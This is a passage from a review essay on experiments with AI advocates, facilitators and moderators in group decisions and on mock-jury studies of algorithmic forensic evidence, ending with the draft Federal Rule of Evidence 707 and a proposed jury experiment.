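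Chiang and colleagues point out that the language model had RiskComp's prediction but no information about how they had trained RiskComp. One advocate's messages included the question "Is the RiskComp model biased against Black defendants?", but it had no information to answer it. A language model given information about the gap in RiskComp's training data could limit its objections to defendants who fall into that gap. It would then oppose fewer correct predictions, and its objections would give group members a specific reason to doubt a prediction.

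### The most accurate groups rated themselves lowest

After the last case, participants rated their own performance and their team on five-point scales. Members of the most accurate groups, those with the interactive advocate against the AI, rated their performance lowest, at 4.11 on average, compared with 4.42 in groups with the one-off advocate against the AI. They also found the information from their teammates less useful than members of groups without an advocate did (3.82 compared with 4.41).

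Groups with an interactive advocate wrote about 200 more words than groups with no advocate, and the researchers think the constant argument caused discomfort. But participants rated the interactive advocates higher than the one-off ones, both as collaborators and in quality, so they seem to have blamed the friction more on their human teammates than on the model.

In the chat logs, members were also impatient with the AI. It sometimes repeated an argument until they decided to ignore it ("Let the devil dance by its own"). It asked about facts that were not in the file, and its steps took time, so it sometimes replied after the conversation had moved on. When it urged one group to look beyond a man's criminal record, a member answered that he had 19 prior crimes and that there was "no time to rethink". If the gain in accuracy is real, an organization that chose among these designs by asking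 its staff would probably have rejected the best one.

### Support for a member who disagrees

A junior doctor or a new employee may see an error and say nothing, because the people who would have to admit it also make decisions about her career. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI devil's advocate makes it easier for such a person to speak up. They put 48 Koreans into groups of four and randomly assigned three members of each group to be "seniors" and one to be the "junior". The seniors could decide whether the junior received a bonus. The groups made decisions such as which of three candidates to promote. The instructions led the seniors to prefer the safe option and the junior to prefer a bold one.

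Each group held one discussion without AI and one in which GPT-4o posted a gentle counterargument about every eight messages. Participants were more satisfied with the process and the outcome with the AI, and juniors gained the most.

Lee's group then tried to help the junior more directly. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, which covers 24 groups and may include the original 12, some juniors could also send the AI private messages, which it rephrased and posted as its own opinion. Only the junior knew about this channel, so the seniors could not tell whether an objection came from her or from the model. The table gives the juniors' average ratings on scales from 1 to 7.

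| | No AI | AI counterarguments | AI counterarguments and relayed messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling safe to disagree | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalized | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

The private channel had the opposite of the intended effect. Juniors expected their views to count for more if the AI put them forward, but the others passed over them. One senior explained, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." The channel protected juniors from blame, but it also hid that the objection came from a colleague, the one thing that might have made the seniors take it seriously.

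A counterargument that the AI came up with itself worked better, though its benefit was social. One junior said that the AI's dissent meant she was no longer the only one who stood out. Similarly, in *More Isn't Always Better*, individuals with several AI advisers felt less pressure to conform when one adviser disagreed with the others. However, if the seniors ignore the AI's dissent, it may relieve the pressure on the junior without making her any more likely to change their minds.

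The paper also claims that the private channel increased juniors' participation, but the juniors sent no more messages than before. They typed more characters (about 709 versus 578), but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Only 24 people played juniors, and each tried one of the two AI versions, so these averages are rough.

Groups ended up with the seniors' preferred option 80% of the time. Neither option was correct, so these experiments can't show whether the AI improved decisions. They also didn't include an AI recommendation for a junior to challenge. A nurse who suspects that a diagnostic system is wrong would have to contradict both the system and the doctors who believe it. An AI critic might carry more weight in that situation, because the recommendation it disputes would also come from a machine.

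### An AI as a member of the team

A designer could give the AI more authority by making it a full member of the group. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues tested an AI that could discuss and vote on equal terms with the people in its group. According to Chiang and colleagues, people gave it a secondary role because it could not take much part in the group's interaction. Its vote would still count even if people ignored what it said, though, and in a panel of two people and one AI that vote would work like the COMPAS tiebreaker.

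People may listen more if they take the AI for a person. Yan, Han and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, studied 905 people who each joined a ten-minute, three-member text chat. Some chats contained three people, and others included one or two undisclosed AI teammates. Everyone used a neutral name such as Kevin or Bob. About 29% of the participants were the only human in their chat. The groups ranked items for surviving a plane crash, debated what a self-driving car should do in an unavoidable accident, or invented a film plot.

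The researchers made each AI teammate either supportive or contrarian. Supportive teammates encouraged the others and looked for agreement, while contrarian ones questioned the others' assumptions and offered counterarguments. Participants were poor at telling which teammates were AI, but the AI's style still affected them. Contrarian teammates made people feel less safe speaking up and lowered the quality of the discussion, as judged by raters who did not know which groups contained AI. Supportive teammates improved the discussion and did not change how safe people felt speaking up.

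This seems to contradict the good results for devil's advocates. One difference is that participants in the other experiments knew the objections came from a machine playing a role, whereas here they probably thought a person called Kevin kept disagreeing with them. The contrarian also criticized its teammates' ideas, while the most successful advocate in the recidivism groups criticized a prediction tool. People may tolerate a lot of criticism when it is aimed at something none of them made.

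The result for supportive AI teammates is worrying for groups that use AI advice. A teammate that praises and agrees improves the discussion according to raters, who rewarded sharing ideas, engaging with others and bringing the ideas together. The ratings don't directly measure whether the group rejects a wrong recommendation. If all members lean towards a wrong recommendation, an encouraging teammate could make them more comfortable with it.

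How prominently the AI appears also matters when people know it is an AI. In *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (Johnson, Huang and colleagues, 2026), 18 pairs held video calls with a voice agent in three arrangements. The agent sat at a virtual table and could speak at any time, waited at the side until someone invited it in, or stayed in a separate room that each person could visit alone.

When the agent shared a pair's space, the two people cooperated more and examined its points more critically. But politeness made them feel obliged to respond, which gave it more opportunities to influence them. When it was in a separate room, each person could filter what reached the discussion. They tended to use it to strengthen their own case, and they didn't notice its persuasion because it looked like support for what they already thought. This suggests a trade-off for groups with AI advice. Members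 who consult a chatbot privately bring back arguments that the others never saw it make, so the group can't check them together.

### Facts that the group already has

Some groups make bad decisions even though their members together have all the facts. A hidden profile is a task whose best answer members can find only by sharing facts they hold privately. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) gave a hidden profile task to 281 groups of five, with 1,475 participants in all.

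Each group had to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sports event. If a good fact counts as +1 and a bad fact as −1, Eldoron scored 6, Myloria 2 and Cragnio 0. But no member saw all the facts. In each member's briefing, Myloria scored 3 and Eldoron only 1 or 2. Five members voting on their briefings alone would all choose Myloria, so the group could find the best city only by talking.

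The researchers gave some groups a facilitator, either a sixth person or GPT-4o. Both had instructions to get everyone to share what they knew and to keep track of the pros and cons. Neither had any information about the cities. The model posted a message every 90 seconds and whenever someone addressed it. Other groups saw one reminder to share information, and the rest got no help.

| | No help | One reminder | Human facilitator | GPT-4o facilitator |
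|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every member shared at least one fact | 39% | 44% | 47% | 61% |
| Facts the group mentioned favoured the best city | 60% | 48% | 47% | 63% |
| Group chose the best city | 31% | 21% | 30% | 23% |

Groups helped by GPT-4o mentioned 2.9 more of the 30 facts than groups without help, a clear difference. GPT-4o helped mainly by bringing in the quietest members. It addressed someone by name in about two thirds of its messages, compared with a quarter of the human facilitators' messages. Participants found it better than the human facilitators at drawing out and summarizing information, but also more distracting. This is understandable, since it sent about seven messages totaling some 550 words in ten minutes.

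The extra facts did not lead to better choices. The four rates in the last row do not differ significantly, and the groups with GPT-4o chose the best city slightly less often than the groups without help. The margin of error on that difference is about 15 percentage points either way, so GPT-4o is unlikely to have raised the rate by more than about seven points.

The second row shows that 63% of groups with GPT-4o would have chosen the best city if they had simply counted the good and bad facts that came up. But facts about Myloria influenced the groups' choices nearly twice as strongly as facts about Eldoron. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that members were still attached to the city their own briefing had favoured. A simpler explanation they offer is that groups spent so long sharing facts that they had little time to discuss them.

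Groups whose members have all read the same wrong AI recommendation start from a similar position, because everyone leans the same way and the reasons to doubt it may be scattered among them. This trial suggests that collecting those reasons in one chat may not be enough to change the decision. GPT-4o could not recommend a city or point out which facts mattered. A facilitator that did either might help more, or might mislead the group if it got the facts wrong. The chatbot in Yan and Gurkan's energy-drink study supplied important facts, and teams that got them early made better choices than teams that got them late.

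### Moderators that shift the result

In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on a task without a correct answer. In two studies with a total of 879 people, groups of three discussed how to divide real donations, totaling $7,200, among charities. Each group held three five-minute discussions, each about three charities, and members divided the money privately before and after. Groups whose members agreed more had more influence on the final payout, so participants had a reason to compromise.

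The first study compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini as moderators. The second used only Gemini. In some discussions it summarized what people had said, and in others it looked for problems such as agreement without reasons and asked questions about them. The rest had no moderator.

None of the moderators significantly increased agreement, but they had little room to, since the median group scored the maximum of 100 after talking. Participants still clearly preferred to have a moderator. Those who preferred one often said that it made everyone feel included, but the balance of messages among the three members hardly changed, and in the second study they wrote slightly fewer messages in total (14 per discussion instead of 15). In the first study, Gemini wrote about 540 words per discussion, over four times as many as the three people combined.

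Moderators did change where some of the money went. When Gemini asked questions, the average allocation to the Global Fund for Women was 5.5 percentage points lower than in discussions without a moderator, and when Gemini summarized, it was 3.8 points lower. The researchers had not planned this analysis, but both shifts (p < 0.001 for each) would remain significant after a correction for testing all nine charities under both moderators.

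Parisi and colleagues suggest, based on the transcripts, that the moderators restated members' unusual proposals, which made the proposals look more official and gave the other members a number to start from. If so, the model could have shifted the result without any bias for or against the charity. A summary influences a group through what it repeats, and members who regard the moderator as neutral have little reason to check that selection. Participants also reported more trust in the process in the conditions where the moderators shifted the result.

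A moderator that summarizes a discussion about a defendant could have the same effect. If one member mentions the AI's prediction and the moderator repeats it in each summary, the others will see it several times, as happened when members of the recidivism groups reposted the COMPAS prediction. Participants in the charity studies received no recommendation, so this remains untested.

### Several AI advisers at once

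A person or group could consult several AIs that might really disagree, instead of one that is told to argue. Individuals in *More Isn't Always Better* consulted panels of AI advisers, but three advisers made them only slightly more accurate than one did, and five did not clearly help. They relied too much on panels that agreed, and wide disagreement confused them.

Adding advisers should have helped more if their errors had been independent. If such advisers were each right 70% of the time, the majority of three would be right 78% of the time, and the majority of five 84%. Trusting a unanimous panel of three would also be sensible, because it would be right 93% of the time, compared with 70% for the majority of a panel split two to one. Agreement is weaker evidence when advisers share errors, which may be why participants relied too much on panels that agreed.

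The difference between 93% and 70% is a reason to prefer real disagreement to an assigned devil's advocate. An advocate objects whether the prediction is good or bad, so its objection gives no information about the case. When advisers disagree, the group can see which cases need more discussion, provided that the advisers don't all make the same mistakes. The participants in this experiment decided alone, and a group that talked might handle disagreement among advisers better or simply pick whichever adviser agreed with its majority.

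### Older and newer models

The best result for a speaking AI, the interactive advocate against RiskComp, comes from GPT-3.5, which is several generations behind the leading models of 2026. A current model would probably avoid some of the advocate's failures, such as repeating itself and replying late. The minority-support experiments and the hidden-profile trial used GPT-4o, which is also old. The charity studies ran in November 2025 with the most recent models of these studies, though all three were smaller, faster versions rather than their makers' strongest.

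In the charity studies, as in the GPT-4o trial, people liked having the model there and it changed the conversation, but the main outcome did not improve. This makes it less likely that GPT-4o's weaknesses alone explain the earlier result, although groups that already agreed almost completely had little room to improve.

Better models may not make an AI critic safer either. Chiang and colleagues thought GPT-3.5 argued too weakly to change a majority's mind. A stronger model might succeed, but it would then also succeed when the majority was right. As with an advocate that opposes the AI, a persuasive critic of a group that is right 80% of the time would have to be at least four times as likely to correct a wrong majority as to mislead a right one, or it would make the group less accurate.

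## Mock juries, risk scores and AI-generated forensic evidence

Unlike groups that have a chatbot in their discussion, jurors usually hear about an algorithm from a witness whom lawyers for both sides have questioned, and they can't consult the algorithm themselves. Researchers have studied algorithmic evidence almost entirely with people who read about a trial and answered alone, so there is little evidence on whether discussion protects jurors from a machine's mistakes.

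### How a jury differs from an online group

Most of the advised groups in experiments had two to four members. A US criminal jury usually has twelve, although some states use six or eight for certain cases. Since a 2020 Supreme Court ruling, all jurors must agree to convict someone of a serious crime. Jurors who stay divided can report a deadlock, which the recidivism groups couldn't do. The recidivism groups had also seen COMPAS succeed and fail on practice cases, while a juror encounters a forensic algorithm once and seldom learns whether the verdict was right.

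Some groups predicting recidivism broke ties by adopting the COMPAS prediction, but a jury that follows its instructions breaks them in favour of the defendant, because the prosecutor must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. Robert MacCoun and Norbert Kerr reported in 1988 that in mock jury deliberations, jurors who favoured acquittal tended to win over those who favoured conviction when the jury was about evenly split. If that holds for algorithmic evidence, deliberation should weaken the evidence's influence when it points to guilt and strengthen it when it points to innocence, whether or not the algorithm is right.

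Another difference is that the algorithm's output covers only part of what the jury must decide. COMPAS predicted exactly what the groups had to predict, whereas a bullet-matching algorithm estimates only whether two bullets came from the same gun. The jury still has to decide who fired it, so jurors can believe the algorithm and acquit. Invented cases also have no known correct verdict, so mock-trial experiments rarely measure overreliance. They measure sensitivity, meaning whether jurors convict more often when the evidence is strong than when it is weak.

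Mock jurors who answer alone are much cheaper to study than mock juries that deliberate, but their answers can be a poor guide to what juries would do. In a simplified model based on older jury research, a jury convicts if at least eight of its twelve members initially favour conviction, and otherwise acquits or deadlocks.

| Share of individuals who would convict | Chance that a jury of twelve starts with at least eight votes to convict |
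|---|---|
| 45% | 11% |
| 55% | 30% |
| 65% | 58% |
| 75% | 84% |

If an algorithm's testimony raised the share of individuals who would convict from 55% to 65%, it would nearly double the share of juries that convict. In an experiment with a few hundred people answering alone, such a rise could easily fail to reach statistical significance. But if only 5% of individuals would convict, even doubling that share would hardly ever change a jury's verdict.

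### Risk scores in commitment trials

About twenty US states can confine people convicted of sexual offences after they have served their sentences, if a court finds them likely to offend again. In many of these "sexually violent predator" trials a jury decides, so jurors must weigh predictions like those COMPAS makes. The usual tools are actuarial, meaning they add up points for facts such as age and earlier offences and look up how often people with that total reoffended. They are much simpler than modern AI, but they pose the same problem of how far to trust a statistical prediction about one person.

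The psychologist Daniel Krauss and several co-authors have studied how jurors weigh clinical and actuarial testimony in simulated commitment trials and in simulated death penalty hearings, where jurors may also have to judge future dangerousness. In most of these experiments mock jurors answered alone, and an expert's clinical opinion usually influenced them more than actuarial testimony did, although statistical predictions are generally more accurate. In a 2007 commitment-trial experiment, jurors encouraged to think analytically gave more weight to actuarial testimony, while those encouraged to go by feeling gave more to the clinician.

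Krauss and Lee added deliberation to a simulated death penalty case in 2003, and the preference for the clinician seems to have persisted. If so, discussion didn't correct a known mistake in weighing evidence. That fits Laughlin's account, because nobody can prove in a jury room that a formula predicts violence better than a psychologist does. But this is one experiment, and its risk score didn't come from AI.

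Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues surveyed people who had deliberated on real commitment juries in Texas. The jurors said that the risk scores mattered but that other factors mattered more. A survey taken after the verdict can't separate the views jurors brought into the jury room from those they picked up from other jurors, and people don't always report accurately what influenced them.

### Machine learning in sentencing and bail

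The closest test of AI risk scores is a master's thesis from Arizona State University, *Publics' Perceptions of Machine Learning Based Risk Assessments* (Fine, 2021). It reports two online experiments in which everyone answered alone. In the first, 361 US residents read about a man convicted by a jury of setting fire to his ex-girlfriend's workplace. A neuroscientist had scanned his brain and rated him at low or high risk of reoffending. Some readers were told that the rating came from the neuroscientist's own judgment, and others that it came from a machine learning algorithm that had analysed the scan.

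Readers rated the algorithm's assessment as less ethical than the expert's (3.75 against 4.48 on a nine-point scale) and were less willing to see courts use it (3.75 against 4.24). The thesis reports the same test result for both differences (F = 9.352, p = 0.002), although the second is clearly smaller. Recalculating the second result from the averages and their spread gives a p-value of about 0.04, so the evidence that readers were less willing to see courts use the algorithm is weaker than the thesis suggests.

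The punishments people recommended did not depend on whether the risk rating came from the expert or the algorithm. Fine concludes that people's doubts about machine learning did not affect their decisions. But whether the man was rated low or high risk had no significant effect on punishment either (p = 0.31), so the experiment had little chance of showing that people gave one source more weight than the other.

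Readers thought the man was more likely to reoffend after a high-risk rating (7.05 out of 9) than after a low-risk one (6.31). They also found a high-risk rating far more believable than a low-risk one (5.54 against 3.64), whoever had produced it. Most readers apparently thought the man was dangerous from the start and accepted the assessment when it agreed with them. If all the members of a jury started with that view, discussion would give them more reasons to disbelieve a low score, whether or not the score was right.

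In the second experiment, 447 people made bail decisions in three cases, with an assessment from an expert, a checklist or a machine learning algorithm. Fine told them that a committee had found all three methods 90% accurate, and every defendant was described as "generally low risk". Participants still put the chance that the defendant would come to court at only about 57%, and this hardly differed between the methods. They were equally likely to grant bail under all three, but they recommended the expert most strongly, with a rating of 72 on a scale up to 100, compared with 64 for the checklist and 54 for the algorithm.

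The average bail amount was higher after the algorithm's assessment ($29,349) than after the checklist's ($16,323), but not significantly different from the expert's ($26,109). Fine suspects this was a fluke. Judges set bail, and in most states they also set sentences except in death penalty cases, so both experiments are better evidence about the public's attitude to AI risk scores than about juries.

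### A bullet-matching algorithm in the witness box

Juries more often encounter statistical software through forensic algorithms. When a gun fires, ridges inside the barrel scratch the bullet. Examiners traditionally compare two bullets under a microscope and judge by eye whether the scratches agree. A newer method scans the bullets in three dimensions, extracts a profile of the scratches on each raised band, and feeds measures of similarity to a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. The model produces a match score between 0 and 1.

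Rogers and Vanderplas (2023), in *Demonstrative Evidence and the Use of Algorithms in Jury Trials*, tested how mock jurors respond to such a score. They analysed answers from 569 jury-eligible Americans recruited online, who each answered alone. Participants read testimony about an attempted robbery in which the only evidence against the defendant was a comparison between a bullet from the scene and a gun from his car.

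The researchers created 12 versions by varying the firearms examiner's conclusion (match, no match or inconclusive), whether the testimony included the algorithm, and whether it included pictures. Where the algorithm appeared, its score was 0.989 for a match, 0.034 for no match and 0.34 for an inconclusive result, and one of its developers testified about how it worked and what its limits were.

When the examiner declared a match, 62% of the jurors would have convicted Cole, compared with 7% after an inconclusive result and 5% when he ruled out a match. By the simplified rule above, a jury drawn from the people who read about a match would start with at least eight votes to convict 48% of the time and with four or fewer 5% of the time. The other 47% of the time it would start with five to seven, close to an even split, where deliberation has the most room to change the outcome.

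Adding the algorithm had little effect on how likely people thought it was that Cole had committed the crime or that his gun had fired the bullet. Rogers and Vanderplas had worried that jurors would mistake the match score for a probability of guilt, but they found no sign of this. People who saw a score of 0.34 gave estimates no closer to 34% than people who saw no score did.

It is harder to tell whether the algorithm affected trust, because most participants gave high ratings. On the seven-point scale for the reliability of the examiner's comparison, 89% chose one of the top two answers, and 94% did so for his credibility. Of the 259 people who read the developer's testimony, 250 rated him as moderately or extremely credible. When most ratings are already this high, an algorithm can't raise them much. The researchers call this scale compression and suggest that future experiments include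 a tougher cross-examination or instructions from the judge, to give jurors some reason for doubt.

On a five-point scale, jurors rated their understanding of the algorithm at about 3.8 on average, and their understanding of the examiner's own method at about 4.2. That gap might matter during deliberation, because a juror who only partly understands an algorithm would find it hard to explain its flaw to other jurors, or to recognize the flaw when someone else points it out.

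The experiment also can't show overreliance, because the algorithm always agreed with the examiner and jurors never had to choose between them or reject a wrong result. The groups were uneven too, with 259 people in the versions with the algorithm and 310 in those without. Random assignment would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time. People may have quit more often in the algorithm versions because the testimony was longer, which would have left more patient readers in that group.

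### Fingerprints, DNA and enhanced images

Other forensic software reports a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the suspect left the trace than if someone else did. According to Rogers and Vanderplas, mock jurors in a 2018 experiment by Garrett and colleagues thought a suspect was about equally likely to have left fingerprints whether a program called FRStat reported a ratio of 10 or 100,000.

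The chance that the suspect left the prints depends heavily on the likelihood ratio. Suppose the other evidence puts the odds at 1 to 1,000. A ratio of 10 raises them to 1 to 100, or a chance of about 1%. A ratio of 100,000 raises them to 100 to 1, or about 99%. Jurors who treat the two ratios alike give too much weight to the weak match, too little to the strong one, or both. Software that interprets mixed DNA samples also reports likelihood ratios, so jurors could be similarly insensitive to differences in its results.

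In 2024, a judge in King County, Washington, refused to let a jury see a phone video that the defence in a murder trial had enhanced with AI. A limited search found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 in which mock juries deliberated over AI-enhanced images, facial recognition matches or the output of DNA software.

### Whether deliberation repairs misunderstanding

The best evidence on how juries handle difficult forensic science comes from older work on mitochondrial DNA. Mitochondrial DNA passes from mother to child, so maternal relatives share it, and unrelated people match by chance much more often than on an ordinary DNA profile. Valerie Hans, David Kaye and colleagues showed a videotaped robbery trial with contested expert testimony to 480 people called for jury duty in Delaware. These people then deliberated in 60 juries of eight, whereas the jurors in the experiments on algorithms did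 not deliberate.

The prosecution's expert testified that the test would exclude 99.98% of people, so one person in 5,000 would match, or about 100 in a city of 500,000. Some jurors took 99.98% as the chance that the trace came from the defendant, which overstates the evidence because it ignores the other people who would match. Some dismissed the test because 100 people would match, which ignores the 499,900 it rules out. Errors that favoured the defence were more common.

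On the whole, jurors understood the evidence moderately well, and those with more education and more mathematics and science courses understood it better. The researchers concluded that most jurors can use such evidence, but courts should expect some errors.

The experiment is a weaker test of deliberation than its size suggests. The researchers varied the help that jurors received, such as permission to take notes or ask questions, and a notebook or checklist about the evidence, but every jury deliberated. No comparison group heard the trial and answered the questions twice without talking, so an improvement after deliberation could have come from discussion or from having longer to think. The results are much better evidence of what jurors thought before deliberating than of how discussion changed their views.

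How many errors discussion could correct depends on which of Laughlin's rules juries follow. An experiment on DNA statistics that Jonathan Koehler published in 2001 provides an example. He told people how common a DNA profile was and asked how many people in a population of 500,000 would share it. According to Rogers and Vanderplas, 60.7% answered correctly when he gave the number as a frequency, such as one in so many people, and 42.1% when he gave it as a probability. The table applies these rates to juries of twelve, on the assumption that jurors make their errors independently.

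| How the jury settles the question | Right answer, given a probability | Right answer, given a frequency |
|---|---|---|
| One juror alone | 42% | 61% |
| Majority of twelve, with a coin toss for ties | 29% | 77% |
| Any two jurors who have the answer persuade the rest | 99% | over 99% |

This question is simple arithmetic, so the result is probably close to the last row if a juror raises it during deliberation. Most disputes about an algorithm are harder to settle. For example, judging whether a bullet-matching program works on a model of gun that is new to it requires validation studies, and jurors know only what the witnesses told them about those studies.

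In 2017, Jessica Salerno and colleagues found that jurors may persuade one another by talking about experts rather than their research. Their mock jurors heard two opposing scientific experts, one with a strong argument and one with a weak one, and gave verdicts before and after deliberating in groups. Groups were more likely to reach the verdict that the stronger science supported when members on that side talked about the experts, such as their credentials, than when they talked about the quality of the research. Such comments helped because the jurors making them happened to be right. A juror who trusted the weaker expert could have used credentials just as well, and an algorithm's reputation could persuade jurors in the same way.

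### Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707

A jury sees an algorithm's output only if a judge admits it as evidence. In US federal courts, Rule 702 allows expert testimony only if the judge finds it more likely than not that the testimony rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods, reliably applied. The rule covers an expert who uses AI, but it doesn't clearly apply when a non-expert presents the output. The judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) gives the example of a facial recognition result presented by a witness who "pressed the button" and doesn't know how the system works. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin writes that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was the perpetrator.

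The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules drafted a new Rule 707 to close the gap. In its May 2025 report, it recommended releasing the draft for public comment (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2025). The comment period ran from August 2025 to February 2026. The committee held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026).

Many commenters, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said that courts already face AI evidence without expert testimony, especially in criminal cases. A few thought there was no problem to solve yet, and most found the term "machine-generated" too broad. The National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the American Association for Justice, a trial lawyers' group, feared the rule would cover ordinary location data and surveillance footage. Others objected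 that poorer litigants could not afford the technical experts they would need.

On May 7, 2026, the committee decided not to recommend action for the time being. It revised the text instead.

| | Draft for public comment, 2025 | Revised draft, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | "Machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert | A product of "artificial intelligence" offered without an expert |
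| Standard | The reliability requirements of Rule 702 | The same requirements, written out in the rule |
| Proving reliability | No separate provision on experts | An expert ordinarily, other proof in exceptional circumstances |
| Advance notice to the other side | Not required | Required |
| Main exception | Simple scientific instruments | Facts that a court may accept without proof |

The committee agreed that the revised version would need another round of public comment, but chose to hear from specialists in the autumn first. On October 15 it held expert panels in Boston, where, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026), panelists struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software. Rule 707 is still a draft under study and binds no court. According to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), it could not take effect until more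 than three years after May 2026. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the wider project on AI rules.

The committee's note to the revised draft points out that lawyers can cross-examine a human expert, which helps the jury weigh the testimony, but nobody can cross-examine a program. The note therefore suggests that judges consider telling jurors that machine output can be wrong and that they should not assume it is reliable just because a machine produced it.

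Such an instruction would apply equally to good and bad output, so it could have the same drawback as a devil's advocate that objects to every prediction. Cross-examining someone who understands the system is more useful because it can give jurors a specific reason to doubt this particular result, and they can repeat that reason in the jury room.

### The experiment nobody has run

Each of the studies of jurors has some of the features of a jury weighing AI evidence, and none has all of them.

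| Study | Evidence | How jurors decided | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | Machine learning risk rating | Alone | Deliberation, and a known right answer |
| Rogers and Vanderplas | Bullet-matching algorithm | Alone | Deliberation, and any wrong result |
| Garrett and colleagues | Fingerprint software | Alone | Deliberation |
| Krauss and Lee | Actuarial risk testimony | Deliberated | AI |
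| Hans, Kaye and colleagues | Mitochondrial DNA | Deliberated | An algorithm, and jurors who did not deliberate |
| Salerno and colleagues | Opposing scientific experts | Deliberated | An algorithm |

No published experiment appears to have had juries deliberate over the output of a modern AI system. Findings about online groups and COMPAS risk scores, or about mock jurors who answered alone, therefore don't establish whether real juries rely too much or too little on AI evidence.

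An experiment to fill the gap could use bullets fired from known guns, so that the researchers know when the algorithm is right. They would film a short trial and show half of the juries a correct match and the other half a false match with an equally high score. Within each half, some juries would hear the developer explain the program and face cross-examination about its errors. The rest would hear only a technician who had run it, the situation Rule 707 addresses.

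Every juror would privately estimate the chance that the bullet came from the defendant's gun, once after the evidence and again after deliberation. This question has a known answer, so asking it separately from the verdict would let the researchers measure overreliance. Other participants would watch the same trial and answer twice without talking, which would separate the effect of discussion from that of more time. Combining the votes of twelve of these participants, chosen at random, would give a nominal jury to compare with the juries that deliberated.

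If deliberation leads jurors to discount bad evidence, their belief in the false match should fall while their belief in the correct match holds steady or rises. If juries treat the algorithm as an authority, belief in both should rise. If they resolve their doubts in the defendant's favour, convictions should fall in both cases, perhaps without much change in what jurors believe about the gun.

The main obstacle is cost. To detect a difference in conviction rates as large as 30% versus 58%, researchers would need about 45 juries, or 540 people, in each condition. Detecting a difference of 15 percentage points would take about 170 juries, or just over 2,000 people, in each of the four conditions. Six-person juries, which some states use, would halve the number of people needed, but a smaller jury is less likely to include someone who notices what is wrong with the match.
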